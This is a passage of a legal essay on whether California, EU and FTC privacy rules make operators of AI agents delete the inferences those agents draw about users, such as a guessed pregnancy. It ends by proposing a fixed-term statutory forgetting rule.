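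Under section 1798.105 of the *California Consumer Privacy Act*, people can ask a business to delete personal information that it "has collected from the consumer", but the right of access in section 1798.110 covers information collected *about* the consumer. Bonta and Lee relied on this difference in wording to reject the suggestion that a business need not disclose inferences it had generated rather than collected. They wrote that the right of access covers everything collected "about" a person, "not just information collected *from* the consumer". The same reasoning works against anyone who wants an inference deleted, because the business didn't collect the inference from them. The National Law Review's *California Attorney General Clarifies Inferences Are Personal Information* accordingly advised businesses that they arguably don't have to delete inferences they generated internally.

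A later part of section 1798.105 seems to give the woman only a weak argument for broader deletion. It requires the business to delete "the consumer's personal information from its records", without the words "from the consumer", but it describes how to carry out a request under the narrower right. Even if the argument succeeded, the operator could rely on exceptions for services the user reasonably expects and for internal uses in line with her expectations.

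California's statute defines collection to include observing someone's behaviour, so the right to delete covers her three questions and the agent's activity logs. She can have that evidence deleted, but the operator may be able to keep the conclusion it drew, which is almost the reverse of the forgetting rule.

The right to correction produces an even odder result. It applies to any inaccurate personal information a business maintains, whatever its source, so the woman can have the line corrected if she is not pregnant but has no clear right to have it deleted if she is. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, write that under California law a system's conclusions about a user can be as regulated as the user's own statements. They are right about access and correction, but the statute seems to treat the two differently for deletion.

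Even without a request, a business may not keep personal information for longer than is "reasonably necessary" for the purpose it disclosed, and it must tell people how long it intends to keep each category or how it decides. Inferences are a category of personal information, so an operator should have a retention period for them. But the operator chooses the period, and an agent's open-ended purpose causes the same difficulty as in Europe.

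### The rule California wrote for data brokers

California's deletion rules for data brokers, companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship, cover inferences. Since August 2026, brokers have had to carry out deletion requests that residents submit once through a state website. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism* requires a broker to delete any inference based even partly on data from third parties. After the first deletion, the underlying statute, the Delete Act, requires the broker to delete any newly acquired information about the person at least every 45 days. In effect, this limits how long brokers can keep inferences about people who have made a request.

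The same regulations define "reproductive health care data" to include information about someone looking for prenatal vitamins, and any inference from that information. They also define deletion as permanent and complete erasure, although a broker may instead remove identifying details from the data. A broker can delay this for backups until it restores them or uses them commercially.

None of this protects the woman from her own agent. Brokers do not have to delete data they collected directly from someone as a "first party". The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define a first party as a business with which the consumer intends and expects to interact, which describes the operator of an agent she chose to use. Lawmakers may have assumed that people can look after themselves in a relationship they entered knowingly. That is reasonable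 for a shop's record of their purchases, but much less so for inferences about them that they have never seen.

### What regulators say about agents

*IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026) is the regulators' statement closest to the forgetting rule. CIANum, a French council on AI and digital affairs, published it in July with the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The note warns that an agent can deduce more and more about its user's private life by combining sources, and may then use these deductions without saying so. It also says that storage periods are harder to control when an agent has several scattered memories. For instance, a user who deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent may struggle to find out whether its contents remain in any of the agent's memories.

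The note suggests that operators could limit the size of agents' memories and have the contents expire automatically. It also proposes separate memories for separate agents and tasks, and a record of which data and agents contributed to each task. That record would provide part of the lineage needed for deletion. But the note doesn't specify when memories should expire or treat inferences differently from other memories, so a stated peanut allergy would expire along with a guess about pregnancy. Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm, describes the note as exploratory and non-binding.

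In January 2026, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office published a report on agents that is not formal guidance. The risks it listed included agents using more personal information than a task needs and unintentionally inferring sensitive information. In February, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published more practical advice, which included keeping memories separate and limiting how long they last. Ignoring such advice isn't in itself illegal, but a regulator might cite it when deciding whether an operator kept data longer than necessary.

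### When the model itself holds the data

If an operator trains a model on its users' chats, the law may apply to the model as well. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took the view that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of anyone extracting that data from it or obtaining it through ordinary questions. According to the CNIL's *AI* (2025), the GDPR often applies to such models because they can memorise their training data. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024) similarly added AI systems "capable of outputting personal information" to the forms that personal information can take.

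The CNIL also suggests that developers can avoid processing personal data by putting robust filters around a model. Filters can stop a model from revealing an inference but do not remove it from the weights. European regulators may therefore accept hiding an inference instead of unlearning it, provided that the filters withstand attack.

### Whether the Digital Omnibus changes any of this

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would have narrowed the definition of personal data to exclude information held by a company that can't reasonably identify the person. This would have mattered for companies that receive data without names, but it would have made little difference to an agent's memories about its user, because the operator usually knows who the user is. An earlier leaked draft would have weakened protection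 for inferred data more, by limiting Article 9 to data that directly reveals a sensitive trait. That would have undone much of *OT*, but the Commission dropped the change before publishing the proposal.

EU governments have since rejected the new definition as well. Truth on the Market reported that a compromise text in May 2026 had removed it. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position governments agreed on 21 October keeps the existing definition. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

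The Commission's proposal did not change the storage limit or the right to erasure, and its more important effect on agents would be indirect. Governments also want to make it easier to train AI on personal data, which *AI* (2026), from the Austrian privacy group noyb, calls a massive loophole. If more operators train on their users' chats, more inferences will end up in model weights, where retention limits can't be reliably enforced.

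### Orders to delete what a company built

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than most regulators in making companies give up what they derived from data. Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, had told users it would delete their pictures when they deactivated their accounts, but kept them. A 2021 settlement required it to delete the pictures, the numerical descriptions of faces it had computed without users' consent, and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. These three correspond closely to an agent's raw records, embeddings and weights.

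In 2022 the operator of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy the algorithms it had built with data collected without parents' permission. The FTC had also accused it of keeping children's data indefinitely. A 2023 case against Amazon dealt more directly with derived records. According to the FTC, Amazon kept written transcripts of what children had said to its Alexa assistant even after their parents had asked it to delete the recordings. Amazon paid $25 million, and the order barred it from developing products with data covered by deletion requests.

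All three companies settled, so no court tested how far the FTC's powers extend. The FTC also issued the orders over unlawful collection or broken promises, not the mere age of an inference. If a statute made it unlawful to keep an inference beyond its deadline, an operator that trained a model on expired inferences might face a similar order to delete the model, which is a strong reason to keep agents' memories out of training. The European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion also allows for authorities to order the erasure of a whole model if the developer trained it on unlawfully processed data and milder measures are not enough.

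### An order to keep what users had deleted

Courts can also order companies to keep data that privacy law requires them to delete. The New York Times and other publishers, who are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that chats users had deleted might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

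The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most use of OpenAI's models by outside developers. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or developers with an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. OpenAI objected, but a district judge upheld the order in June. In October the parties agreed to end it, and OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats stopped as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved and continue preserving logs from certain accounts that the publishers identified.

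The court's preservation order covered outputs, which include replies such as "since you're expecting, avoid the brie." A user who deleted that reply while the order was in force removed it from her account but not from OpenAI's storage. The order lasted 136 days, so an operator that normally kept such material for 30 days could have ended up with 166 days' worth. A short retention limit still helps, because a court can't preserve what the operator deleted before the order. The right to deletion wouldn't simply override such an order under either the GDPR, which makes an exception for legal claims, or California's law, which makes one for legal obligations.

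### What a statute would have to add

| | GDPR | California, operator of an agent | California, data broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover inferences? | Yes, in most cases | Yes, if they form part of a profile | Yes |
| Can the person demand deletion? | Yes, on certain grounds | Doubtful | Yes, with exceptions |
| Must the company delete without a request? | When its purpose ends | When keeping them is no longer reasonably necessary | After one request, repeatedly |
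| Is there a fixed period? | No | No | 45 days |

A mandatory forgetting rule would mainly add to existing law a fixed time limit that doesn't depend on the operator's purpose. Colorado's 24-hour condition shows that lawmakers can set such a limit for inferences. The statute would also have to count the time from when the oldest record behind the inference arrived, so that the agent can't restart the clock by rewriting the inference.

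California defines an inference as the derivation of "information, data, assumptions, or conclusions" from other information. That definition is broad enough to use, but it needs a rule for entries that may or may not be inferences. The law could presume that an entry is an inference unless the operator can point to the message in which the user said it. The duty to delete would have to cover everything written on the basis of an inference, and conclusions about people other than the user, such as the user's sister. Deletion should include erasure from backups by a deadline, and the operator would have to keep the records an inspector needs to check compliance.

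Lawmakers would also have to decide whether raw records must expire. As a compromise, they could let operators keep old records for the user to read and search, but forbid them to run a model over those records to rebuild an expired profile. This limit on use would be harder to check than an expiry date.

The statute needs a separate rule for inferences preserved under court orders. It could require an operator to move them to separate storage that the agent can't read, use them only for the case, and delete them within a fixed time after the case ends. It could also require judges to consider whether a sample would be enough before ordering a company to keep everyone's chats.
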